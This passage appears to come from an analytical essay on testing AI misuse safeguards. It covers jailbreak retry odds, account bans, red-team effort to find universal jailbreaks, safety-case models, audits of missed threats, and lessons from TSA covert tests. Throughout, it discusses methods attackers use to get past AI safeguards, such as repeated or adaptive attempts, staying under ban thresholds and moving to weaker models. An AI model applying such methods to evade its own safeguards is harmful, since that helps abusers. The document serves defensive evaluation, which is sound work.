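If a harmful request succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), assuming the tries are independent. That assumption is doubtful if the attacker just repeats the same request. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a correlation of 0.62 between such repeats. With that correlation, a standard model for this kind of data (the beta-binomial) puts the chance of at least one success in 50 repeats at only about 15%.

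An attacker who changes his approach after each refusal probably has a success rate closer to 92% than to 15%. Testers can check this by continuing after refusals and plotting the share of testers who have succeeded after each try.

Cisco, the network equipment company, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 models. In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4. Those higher rates are about what five independent single-message tries would produce on Claude Opus 4.5 and ten on GPT-5.4. But the rate fell on all three Amazon models, so continuing the conversation doesn't always help the attacker.

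Bans make retries costly. If each try succeeds with probability s and each failed try leads to a ban with probability b, the chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is

s / (s + (1 − s)b).

With s at 5%, this gives:

| Chance that a failed try leads to a ban | Accounts that succeed first | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
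| 50% | 10% | 10.5 |
| 100% | 5% | 20 |

Reviewers who ban an account after only one in ten failed tries still stop about two-thirds of accounts from ever succeeding, though they would look useless in a test that scores single answers. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Needing twenty accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires a different person's identity document, but only a nuisance if an email address is enough.

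Bans also matter for attacks that take many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and argues that the effort an attacker needs grows exponentially if every turn requires its own jailbreak. That holds if each failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. If he can retry each step freely, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Someone who needs 20 answers, with a 5% chance of success per try, needs about 400 tries instead of 20. If one failure in ten gets an account banned, he will also go through about 38 accounts. The argument therefore depends heavily on account bans, though OpenAI also expects the model's work to get worse when every turn needs a separate jailbreak.

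A filter can also become stricter as a user looks more suspicious. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. If the chance of success per try fell from 5% to 1% after the tenth refusal, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries would be 60% instead of 92%. To measure this effect, testers have to stay on the same account, because switching to a new one for each attempt would reset the suspicion.

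Single-try refusal rates are still useful, but they are easier to interpret when converted into the number of tries an attacker needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tries were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to get past Astra and 2.4 to get past Sol. This is a real improvement, but without bans or stricter treatment, the extra tries take only a few more minutes.

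### Hours instead of percentages

Since a patient attacker gets past most filters eventually, many red teams now measure how much work that takes. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most harmful requests in a field such as biology. An attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used this measure on two leading models released six months apart. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older model's safeguards against biological misuse. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new kind of attack. The attacks worked on 98% of requests to the older model and 89% to the newer one, so a test that measured only the final success rate would have shown little progress.

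The 40-fold increase is rough. If each time comes from a single search, and every minute of searching has the same chance of success, two searches of the same model would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. The increase was probably real, especially as the first weakness was already public and the second was not, but the true factor could be much smaller or larger than 40. Several experts working separately on each model would give a better estimate.

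Progress was also uneven. On one model, experts took five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for another kind of misuse. AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

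A real attacker would need a different number of hours than these testers did. AISI expects a novice to take far longer. OpenAI gave its testers inside access and selectively switched off some safeguards and enforcement for them, which may have removed bans that would have slowed an outsider. A report of effort should therefore state the testers' skill, what they could see, which layers were on and how many accounts they lost.

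### Anthropic's bounties

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of this kind. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its input and output classifiers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten harmful questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

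One report at first seemed to succeed because a software error let a little text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the classifiers, which is fair in a study of classifiers. In a test of the whole filter it would be a failure, because an attacker can exploit a fault in any part.

The rule of three also applies to hours. If discoveries come at a steady rate, finding none in 4,720 hours means that each takes at least about 1,600 hours on average, with 95% confidence. But this estimate is for the prototype, which refused far more requests than later versions. The version that raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points was tested in that study with automated attacks, not by the 405 people, so it would be wrong to credit one system with both results.

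People later attacked more practical versions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how often they found a high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions:

| Version | Requests by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
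| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the first version drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The people who found them reported an average of 27 hours' work. That figure isn't comparable to the earlier 1,600 hours, mainly because it averages only the people who succeeded, but also because the systems and questions differed. If another 16 people had each given up after 50 hours, the total would be 908 hours for four successes, or 227 hours each. Testers should log the hours of everyone who took part, including those who quit.

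The improvement from the first version to the second is also uncertain. If the two were equally robust, the second would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. A classifier plausibly does better when it sees the request and the answer together, but two vulnerabilities are too few to prove it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack on its final, less compute-intensive system got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. By the rule of three, similar testers would need an average of at least 570 hours to find such an attack, with 95% confidence.

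The words "by similar testers" matter because a bounty with hundreds of participants can still lack the few people who would succeed. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak that got full detail from the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. It is worth paying a small expert team to attack the same version and reporting its hours separately.

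Attackers' claims of success need checking as much as developers' claims of safety. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic reported over 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak, according to HEAL Security. A researcher then claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own product. An independent grader using a scoring rule fixed in advance would settle such disputes more convincingly.

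### Why a fixed list of attacks isn't enough

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured effort in dollars. The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, randomly combined known techniques into 1,000 attacks and had experts assemble another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields. The lower limit for the two strongest models comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results.

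| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The first two rows show how much an expert's choice of attacks matters. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of those the experts chose. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. An average over random attacks would have badly understated what an experienced attacker could do.

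The dollar figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would pay, because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The counts of universal attacks are probably too low, because the automated grader missed about 24% of the harmful answers in a check against human labels. An attack that always worked would therefore score about 76%, just above the 75% cutoff for counting as universal. In biology, where the grader missed a third, the same attack would score about 67% and not be counted. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it doesn't change the ranking, which seems right given the size of the gaps between models.

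A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. Even the experts' 500 attacks were a fixed list. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks, yet AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards in every round of testing that the system card describes, often within hours. Similarly, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the previous model, GPT-5.5, while AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, according to Digital Watch.

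The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed list. AISI's testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, which real attackers can't. OpenAI had also worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so a clean result on a fixed list is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker who adapts.

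Retesting an attack after a repair has the same weakness. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak from these searches succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks at first and on none after OpenAI did further work on the safeguards. To find out whether the whole filter is now harder to beat, testers have to search again from scratch and compare the effort with that of the first search.

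Attackers who fail against a well-defended model can also switch to a less protected one. A universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost $24, according to FAR.AI's summary. A company can't measure the effect of this switching by testing only its own service. Stronger defences still have some value, because the most capable models may offer help that less capable ones can't. AISI argues that protecting the most capable models delays dangerous capabilities from becoming cheap and widely available, which gives everyone else time to prepare.

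### Deterrence and random checks

A filter may also deter people from trying to get past it. Covert tests can't measure this, because the testers know they won't go to prison if they're caught.

In a simple model, whether an attacker tries at all depends partly on what he loses by failing. If he gains G by succeeding and loses L by getting caught, an attempt is worthwhile only if his chance of success is above L / (G + L). When L is nine times G, he needs a chance above 90%, so a checkpoint that catches just over 10% of smugglers would deter him. If he loses nothing when a chatbot refuses his request, L is zero and any chance of success makes it worth trying. A chatbot that refuses 99% of harmful requests may deter fewer people than a mediocre checkpoint.

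This is too simple for many attackers. Someone who plans to die won't fear prison, although he may fear wasting months of preparation. People also act on what they believe the hit rate is. The news that 67 of 70 testers had got through US checkpoints may have weakened deterrence even though the checkpoints hadn't changed.

An AI company could measure part of the effect by randomly varying the warning users see after a serious refusal. For instance, it could mention bans and police referrals to only half of them, then count how many in each group make another dangerous request within a month. Reviewers would have to read a sample of the later conversations from both groups. Otherwise the company couldn't tell whether people had given up or become harder to detect.

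Random checks make it harder for an attacker to choose the weakest screening. Suppose a checkpoint has a thorough lane that catches 80% of threats and a quick lane that catches 40%, and each handles half of the passengers. The average detection rate is 60%, but an attacker who can pick his lane has only a 40% chance of being caught. If the checkpoint assigns lanes at random, his chance is 60%, however long he has watched it. The assignment has to come after he can no longer turn back, or he can leave and try again another day.

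Reviewers on an AI service can read random conversations that no classifier has flagged, so that an attacker who has learned what the classifier misses still runs some risk. If reviewers read 1% of all conversations, someone who needs 50 of them has a 39% chance of having at least one read. But on a service with 100 million conversations a month, 1% is a million. Reading 10,000 is more realistic, but the attacker's risk then falls to 0.5%. Random review makes more sense for a smaller group, such as accounts with several serious refusals, where reviewers could perhaps read one conversation in ten.

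A company could also vary its classifier's threshold at random, which works better by account than by request. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of success at a strict setting and 9% at a lenient one, and the company uses each half of the time. If it draws a new setting for every request, an attacker can keep trying until he gets the lenient one, and at least one of 50 tries succeeds 92% of the time, just as with a constant 5% chance. If each account keeps its setting, the figure falls to 69%, because half of the attackers are stuck with the strict one. Attackers can open new accounts, so this too works best when accounts are hard to replace.

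Teams testing a random check should be allowed to learn from their attempts. Each team can make a series of attempts, discuss what happened and plan the next series. If the check works as intended, the teams shouldn't get much better at avoiding it.

### Whether secrecy about thresholds helps

An attacker who knows exactly what triggers a ban can stay just below the threshold. If the threshold is secret, he must either be more cautious, which slows him down, or run a greater risk of losing accounts. OpenAI partly follows this reasoning. In its system card, it says it reviews, restricts and bans accounts but doesn't say at what point, and it leaves out details that might help attackers.

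Keeping a filter's threshold secret gives limited protection if users can learn it by trying. An immediate refusal shows a user that the filter blocks that request, and if he can retry freely, he can test many others. He learns much less from a ban that comes days later, after several different requests. Secrecy is therefore likely to help more with the rules for bans and human review than with the threshold for refusing a single message.

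Secrecy also has drawbacks. Harmless users can't tell why they lost an account, and outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible. Secrecy may also hide a weak filter from everyone except the attackers who have already found the weakness. Cryptographers deal with this by assuming that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, which the owner can easily change. A misuse filter has no exact equivalent of a key, but choosing conversations to review at random comes close, because attackers who know that one in ten will be read still don't know which ones.

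Testers can measure how much secrecy slows attackers by comparing two teams of similar skill. One team sees only what a customer sees, and the other also sees the thresholds and the classifiers' live verdicts. If the first team needs 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak and the second needs five, secrecy adds 45 hours, at least until somebody leaks the details or publishes a working attack. If both need about five hours, the company gains almost nothing by hiding the thresholds.

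Whatever the result, the company should say publicly that it bans accounts and reports serious cases to the police, because a penalty can deter only people who know about it.

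## How to check test results against real attacks

A company that uses a covert test's failure rate to forecast how often attackers will get past the filter is assuming that the testers try what attackers would try, with similar skill and time. It is also assuming that the filter treats testers as it treats everyone else, and that whatever the test counts as a failure would have led to harm.

Probably no test meets all three conditions, but it is usually possible to say which way each breach pushes the result.

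| Condition | The filter looks too strong if | The filter looks too weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Testers resemble attackers | Testers have less skill or time, or obey laws that attackers break | Testers have inside information or can pick the easiest requests |
| The filter behaves as usual | Staff know about the test, or threats are more common than usual | The company switches off bans or holds back repairs |
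| Counted failures lead to harm | A ban counts as a catch, but the attacker carries on | The answer is wrong or gives an attacker nothing new |

To check whether testers resemble attackers, a company can compare its test scenarios with the misuse it has caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. About 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a cyber test that only asks a chatbot questions leaves out how most of these users worked. The comparison is imperfect because attackers Anthropic didn't catch may work differently.

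Small details can affect whether the filter behaves as usual during a test. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red team that finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in the test before the next update. A real attacker who can act on only a few answers a day would get far fewer answers from it in that time, so the test would make the filter look weaker than it is. The developer therefore updates the safeguards during the test after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes first.

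The link between a filter's failure and harm is often the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to help develop guided weapons. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and those that got through would count as failures in a test. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

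Breaches in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. The airport auditors of 2015 were untrained, which probably made the checkpoints look too strong, but they had no reason to be nervous, which may have made the checkpoints look too weak. Nobody knows which effect was larger. But if every breach makes the filter look too weak, the result is an upper limit on how well attackers would do. Clymer and colleagues try to arrange this.

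### From red-team effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one by Clymer and colleagues argues that a chatbot with safeguards adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. It covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer works through five steps:

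1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests for one kind of attack.
2. Red team members try to get them answered. Each answer gets a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's), and each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.
3. The developer adds time for bans and combines the curves into an estimate of the extra time an attacker needs for any number of requests.
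4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they persist, how much harm a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without a chatbot and with an unprotected one.
5. The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded chatbot and subtracts the harm expected without any chatbot.

The safeguards enter this calculation as a delay:

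p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests an attacker has had answered, Q is the number he would make per week on an unprotected chatbot, and E(r) is the extra time he needs to get past the safeguards. He reaches the same chance of success as he would without safeguards, but later, and some attackers give up in the meantime.

In an invented example, 100 people attempt an attack each year. Each week of work raises a person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points without a chatbot and by 0.5 points with a chatbot that has no safeguards. Getting past safeguards doubles the time each request takes, so a week with a safeguarded chatbot adds 0.25 points.

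| Attackers give up after | Attempts | Successes without a chatbot | With an unprotected chatbot | With a safeguarded chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 weeks | 30 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 40 weeks | 20 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 100 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 3.25 |

With the safeguards, the chatbot adds about 2 successes a year instead of 5.2. If each success does $10 million of damage, the added harm is about $20 million a year, which the developer compares with the limit it has set.

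The shape of the red team's curve matters as well as its height. Suppose testers instead need four weeks to find a universal jailbreak and no extra time after that. The most patient attackers then have 36 weeks of unprotected use, and the chatbot adds about 3.4 successes. (Taken literally, the equation gives people who quit after four weeks no chance at all, which is less than they would have without a chatbot. A developer should use the chance without a chatbot as a minimum.)

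The developer also has to keep the estimate up to date, so the red team keeps searching after release. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In the paper's example simulation, a month was fast enough because risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. A month might not be enough if attacks took less time.

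Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and accept that some of its assumptions are false. These seem the hardest to defend:

- **Experts know how long attackers persist.** If the 20 most patient people in the example continued for 80 weeks instead of 40, the chatbot would add about 3.2 successes instead of 2, with exactly the same red-team results.
- **The number of attempts is fixed.** A capable chatbot may attract people who would never have started, which makes the estimate too low. Fear of a police report may put others off, which makes it too high.
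- **The chatbot affects risk only through time.** The estimate is too low if it also helps people do something they could never have managed alone, or choose a more damaging plan.
- **An attack takes at least two weeks.** GAO's investigators had information they judged viable in under 12 working hours. The paper concedes that its argument is difficult to make where a few requests are enough.
- **Attackers ask for the same things in the same order, only more slowly.** A real attacker could change his plan to suit whatever the safeguards let through.

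According to the paper, a developer can make every assumption conservative. This is possible for persistence, for example by assuming that attackers hardly ever give up. But several such assumptions together could make almost any chatbot look too dangerous to release, and the paper warns against raising false alarms. In practice, the model is probably most useful for finding which uncertain input would change the decision.

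### Searching real traffic for misses

A company can also look for threats that have got past its filter. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The chatbot Ash has two filter layers for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. A classifier displays a banner with crisis resources, and the chatbot itself can recommend a hotline. The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. A second language model checked each conversation four times, and psychologists then read the ones that it had flagged but the classifier had not.

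| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings that had to raise a concern | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the second model | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as real risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources from either layer | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot made up for 77 of those misses. A test of the classifier alone would have made the whole filter look much weaker than it was. The stricter rule in December was meant to reduce the psychologists' workload, since 231 of the 276 conversations they read in September showed no risk.

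These counts don't give the classifier's miss rate, because the psychologists didn't check the 456 conversations it had caught. If all of those were genuine, it missed 80 of 536, or 15%. But psychologists also read 600 random conversations without seeing any automated verdict, and found risk in six. That suggests about 200 cases in the full 20,000, of which the classifier missed about 40%. With only six cases to go on, the true miss rate could still be below 20%.

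The chatbot gave crisis resources in all six of those conversations. Stamatis and colleagues use the rule of three to conclude that the filter as a whole fails in at most 0.5% of conversations. That figure is a share of all conversations, nearly all of which involved no risk. Only the six count toward the miss rate, and zero misses in six is consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%.

The method would work less well on people who hide their intent. Users in distress often want help and give some sign of it, but attackers write messages meant to look harmless. The second model and the psychologists would read the same misleading text as the classifier and would probably miss many of the same threats, so the audit would make the filter look stronger than it is. Also, few attackers would agree to share their data for research.

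Missed threats are also hard to find by random sampling because they are so rare. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million conversations a month, the classifier misses ten threats, or one in every ten million conversations. A random sample of 600 conversations would almost never include a missed threat.

An audit for hidden threats therefore needs information that the classifier didn't have. Anthropic started one search from who the users were rather than how suspicious their messages looked, covering 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with notable potential for misuse.

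Companies also learn about misuse from outsiders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Such leads can give a rough hit rate for a company's own filter. If outsiders report 40 cases and the filter had already flagged 30 of them, it catches about 75% of cases like these. Its hit rate across all attacks is probably lower, because attackers whom outsiders notice tend to be easier to catch.

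Testers can also check the audit itself by planting conversations that the classifier is known to miss. If the audit finds 30 of 50 planted conversations and 12 real threats, the total number of real threats is probably about 20, provided that the planted conversations are as hard to find as the real ones.

### What companies' misuse reports add

Reports of real misuse mostly count what companies caught. OpenAI (2025) had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and Guru and colleagues selected 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because their records were detailed enough. If the filter catches 90% of such accounts, it missed about 90 others, but if it catches only 10%, it missed about 7,500.

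Trends in these reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study year and 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Individual cases are more useful for checking which layer did the work. Anthropic describes five in biology:

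| Case | What the classifier did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for altering a virus | Blocked every exchange about it | Investigators looked further because of the content and a link to a military institute, and banned the accounts; the operator was back within days |
| Bird flu research | Blocked such work on stronger models, so it took place on the weakest ones | Investigators found the account after weeks of use, and the company banned it |
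| Grant application on poxviruses | Let it through | The company found the account and banned it |
| Two projects on venoms and toxins | Let most of the work through, by design | The company banned the accounts for breaking its rules on regions |

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, so the cases are not a sound basis for calculating a miss rate. But the cases do show where a test could go wrong. A test of the company's strongest models would not have covered the route that the bird flu researcher used. A test that scored the classifier against its own policy would have found nothing wrong in the toxin cases. In the case of the virus application, one blocked request led investigators to a platform serving dozens of researchers, a benefit of layered filters that a test of single answers can't measure.

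The reports disagree somewhat on how much harm a failure causes. In 2025 OpenAI saw attackers use AI to speed up old methods without gaining new offensive abilities. A year later, Anthropic described individuals running cyber campaigns that would recently have required many skilled people. Some of those campaigns had real victims, including a technology provider from which attackers took more than a terabyte of data. The companies may be judging by different standards, but models also improved a lot in that year, so older estimates of the harm per failure may now be too low.

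One company often sees only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models. One company's records may therefore not show whether a refusal stopped an attack.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

An automated flag and a human review led OpenAI to ban the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. About eight months later, in February 2026, she killed eight people and then herself, according to the authorities.

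Accounts differ on who made the final decision not to tell the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police and management decided against it. Survivors and victims' families have sued, and their complaints allege that a safety team recommended a referral and the company's leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

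In the newer complaints, the plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, who is responsible for public relations and policy. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon said that Lehane wasn't involved in the original decision, that the investigators report to Kwon, and that public relations played no part. The quoted passages don't address whether the investigators recommended a referral. If they did, the reviewers recognized the threat and the failure came later, so retraining reviewers wouldn't fix it.

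OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return also failed. The attacker opened a second account, and O'Leary wrote that the company discovered it only after the attacker's name became public.

A covert test would have scored this case as a success if it counted a ban as a catch, but as a failure if it also checked whether OpenAI told the police or whether the banned user could return. That is a good reason to score those stages separately, though we can't tell from one case how often they fail. Estimating that would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without telling the police, and what their owners did afterwards. It is also unknown whether the police would have prevented the attack if they had been told.

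Even less is public about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Bond reports that the accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT and that Florida has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, but does not mention any flag or review.

### Why airports can fail tests and still have few attacks

TSA turned 25 in November 2026, and there has been no second September 11, even though 67 of 70 attempts succeeded in one covert test. The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try and what happens after the checkpoint, as well as on the screening itself.

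By the rule of three, 25 years without a successful attack is compatible with an expected number of up to about three. If 96% of attackers got through the checkpoint and nothing else stopped them, there could have been up to about three attempts in that time. If other layers stopped 80% of those who got through, there could have been about 16. If the checkpoint stopped half of all attackers instead of 4%, and the other layers still stopped 80% of the rest, there could have been 30. We can't tell from the lack of attacks alone which of these is closest to the truth.

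Other layers of security are a good explanation for the lack of hijackings. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier credits reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who now know to fight back. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, replies that passengers may not realize a hijacking is under way, and that future attackers could bring guns or explosives instead of knives. A locked cockpit door also wouldn't stop a bomb, and at least one of the 2015 testers got a simulated explosive through screening.

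There is some evidence for deterrence. The government introduced universal screening in January 1973, and hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Rahmanan notes that screening wasn't the only cause, but Price argues that even the primitive checks of the time deterred attackers. On the other hand, 11 years have passed since the press reported the 67 failures, without another attack like September 11. Either deterrence doesn't depend much on the checkpoint's actual hit rate, or few people were looking for a chance to attack.

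Successful attacks are most likely rare, despite the failures in covert tests, because very few people try, partly because some expect to be caught. Deterrence is hard to distinguish from a lack of attackers, because someone who never tries leaves no record. The tests also make an attack look easier than it is, since a tester only has to carry an object through the checkpoint, while a bomber needs a device that works. None of this improves the checkpoint's detection rate, and the failures found in the tests would matter much more if more people started trying.

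TSA defends its record partly by pointing to the thousands of prohibited items its officers find each year. The miss rate can't be calculated from these finds, because nobody counts the items that get through. Finding 5,000 guns in a year would mean missing about 9% if passengers carried 5,500, or 75% if they carried 20,000. An increase in finds could mean that screening improved or that passengers carried more guns.

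TSA could estimate the miss rate by searching a random sample of passengers again after the checkpoint. If officers find one gun per 100,000 passengers and a thorough second search finds one more in the same number, the checkpoint misses about half the guns. At that rate, finding ten missed guns would take about a million extra searches. The estimate would also mostly reflect people who forgot they had a gun in their bag, and they are probably easier to catch than someone who has hidden one.

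## What to do after a failed test

After a failed test, the organisation has to report the fault to the people who can fix it, find the cause, choose a repair, set a deadline and test again with new scenarios. TSA has had trouble with nearly all of these steps.

### From the failure to the right repair

If GAO's investigators find a significant and immediate threat to public safety, they stop the test and alert law enforcement. Testers of an AI service should also call the company at once, because it can repair the classifier, unlike the police.

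The results have to reach whoever can fix what failed. TSA's headquarters testers review each test afterwards with the officers and their supervisors. That is a good way to correct a careless pat-down, but a supervisor can't do much about a scanner's software.

The pattern of failures is usually the best guide to the repair:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A few people miss what most of their colleagues catch | Those people's skills or habits | Retrain them |
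| Most people miss the same thing at most sites | The task is too hard or too rushed | Change the procedure |
| A tool doesn't react to a threat it should detect | Wrong settings or a limit of the tool | Check the settings, then retrain or replace the tool |
| Everyone follows the rules and the threat still gets through | A gap in the policy | Rewrite the policy |

TSA responded well to failed tests in early 2016, when its Security Operations office analyzed covert test results from across the country. X-ray operators had repeatedly missed certain categories of objects because the images were hard to interpret in the time they had. TSA told passengers to take larger electronics out of their bags, which gave officers clearer images. Lecturing individual officers would probably have achieved little. Detection improved in a trial at numerous airports, according to GAO, and by September 2018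 the procedure was in use nationwide. When officers had difficulty with a chemical test, a pamphlet explaining the steps seemed enough.

But this analysis was a one-off. In 2019 the office's monthly reports showed which screening processes failed most often, but still left out the root causes and whether the failures clustered at airports of a certain size. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether failures come from a few weak officers or from a procedure that nearly everyone gets wrong.

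Managers can order retraining quickly, but it may not fix the problem. The Department of Homeland Security ordered it for every officer in 2015, yet screening reportedly still failed more than half the time in the 2017 tests. The two tests differed too much to prove that retraining was the wrong repair, but the result is what we would expect if machines or procedures caused many of the failures.

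### Nine vulnerabilities and no deadlines

TSA's Inspection office used to lack the authority to make other offices help with repairs. In 2015 the agency therefore set up a central process that was supposed to give each vulnerability an owner, meaning an office responsible for fixing it. Inspection submitted nine vulnerabilities. By September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them through the process, although it had closed one after two years because a change of policy had dealt with the problem. GAO gave the status of the other eight:

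| Status | Number | Months in the process |
|---|---|---|
| No owner yet | 3 | 4, 5 and 7 |
| Owner assigned | 5 | 9, 9, 18, 26 and 30 |

On average, the eight had been open for 13.5 months, and only three had repairs under way. TSA told GAO that the three without owners got them that same September, so the audit may have sped up those assignments.

Only three of the nine vulnerabilities directly concerned the screening of passengers and bags, so the list is not as bad for airport checkpoints as it looks. TSA also took interim steps on some of the vulnerabilities, such as issuing guidance after it found that explosives specialists were using equipment incorrectly to clear passengers.

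Officials blamed the delays on complicated technology, the number of offices involved and staff turnover. One repair stalled for more than two years, partly because TSA's leadership changed in 2016. These are good reasons to set a distant deadline, but not to skip setting one. The office that was supposed to enforce deadlines hadn't set any, and nobody had the job of escalating a stalled case.

A better process would set three deadlines for each fault. A week should be enough to name an owner and perhaps a month to put an interim measure in place, while the permanent repair may need a year. If the owner misses a deadline, the case should go automatically to someone more senior.

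GAO found in 2016 that TSA headquarters had also failed to track whether airports followed the recommendations from earlier covert tests. TSA responded by requiring improvement plans from airports, and in January 2017 it issued guidance for monitoring the plans.

TSA accepted all nine of the recommendations GAO made in 2019. Two of them asked for deadlines and a way to escalate missed ones, and another asked for clearer guidance on root causes. GAO has recorded action on at least the other six:

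| What GAO recommended | What TSA did |
|---|---|
| Document the reasons for choosing test scenarios | Documented them for both testing offices by September 2019, and GAO closed the recommendation |
| Base airport staff's scenarios more on risk | Introduced a new selection process in April 2019 |
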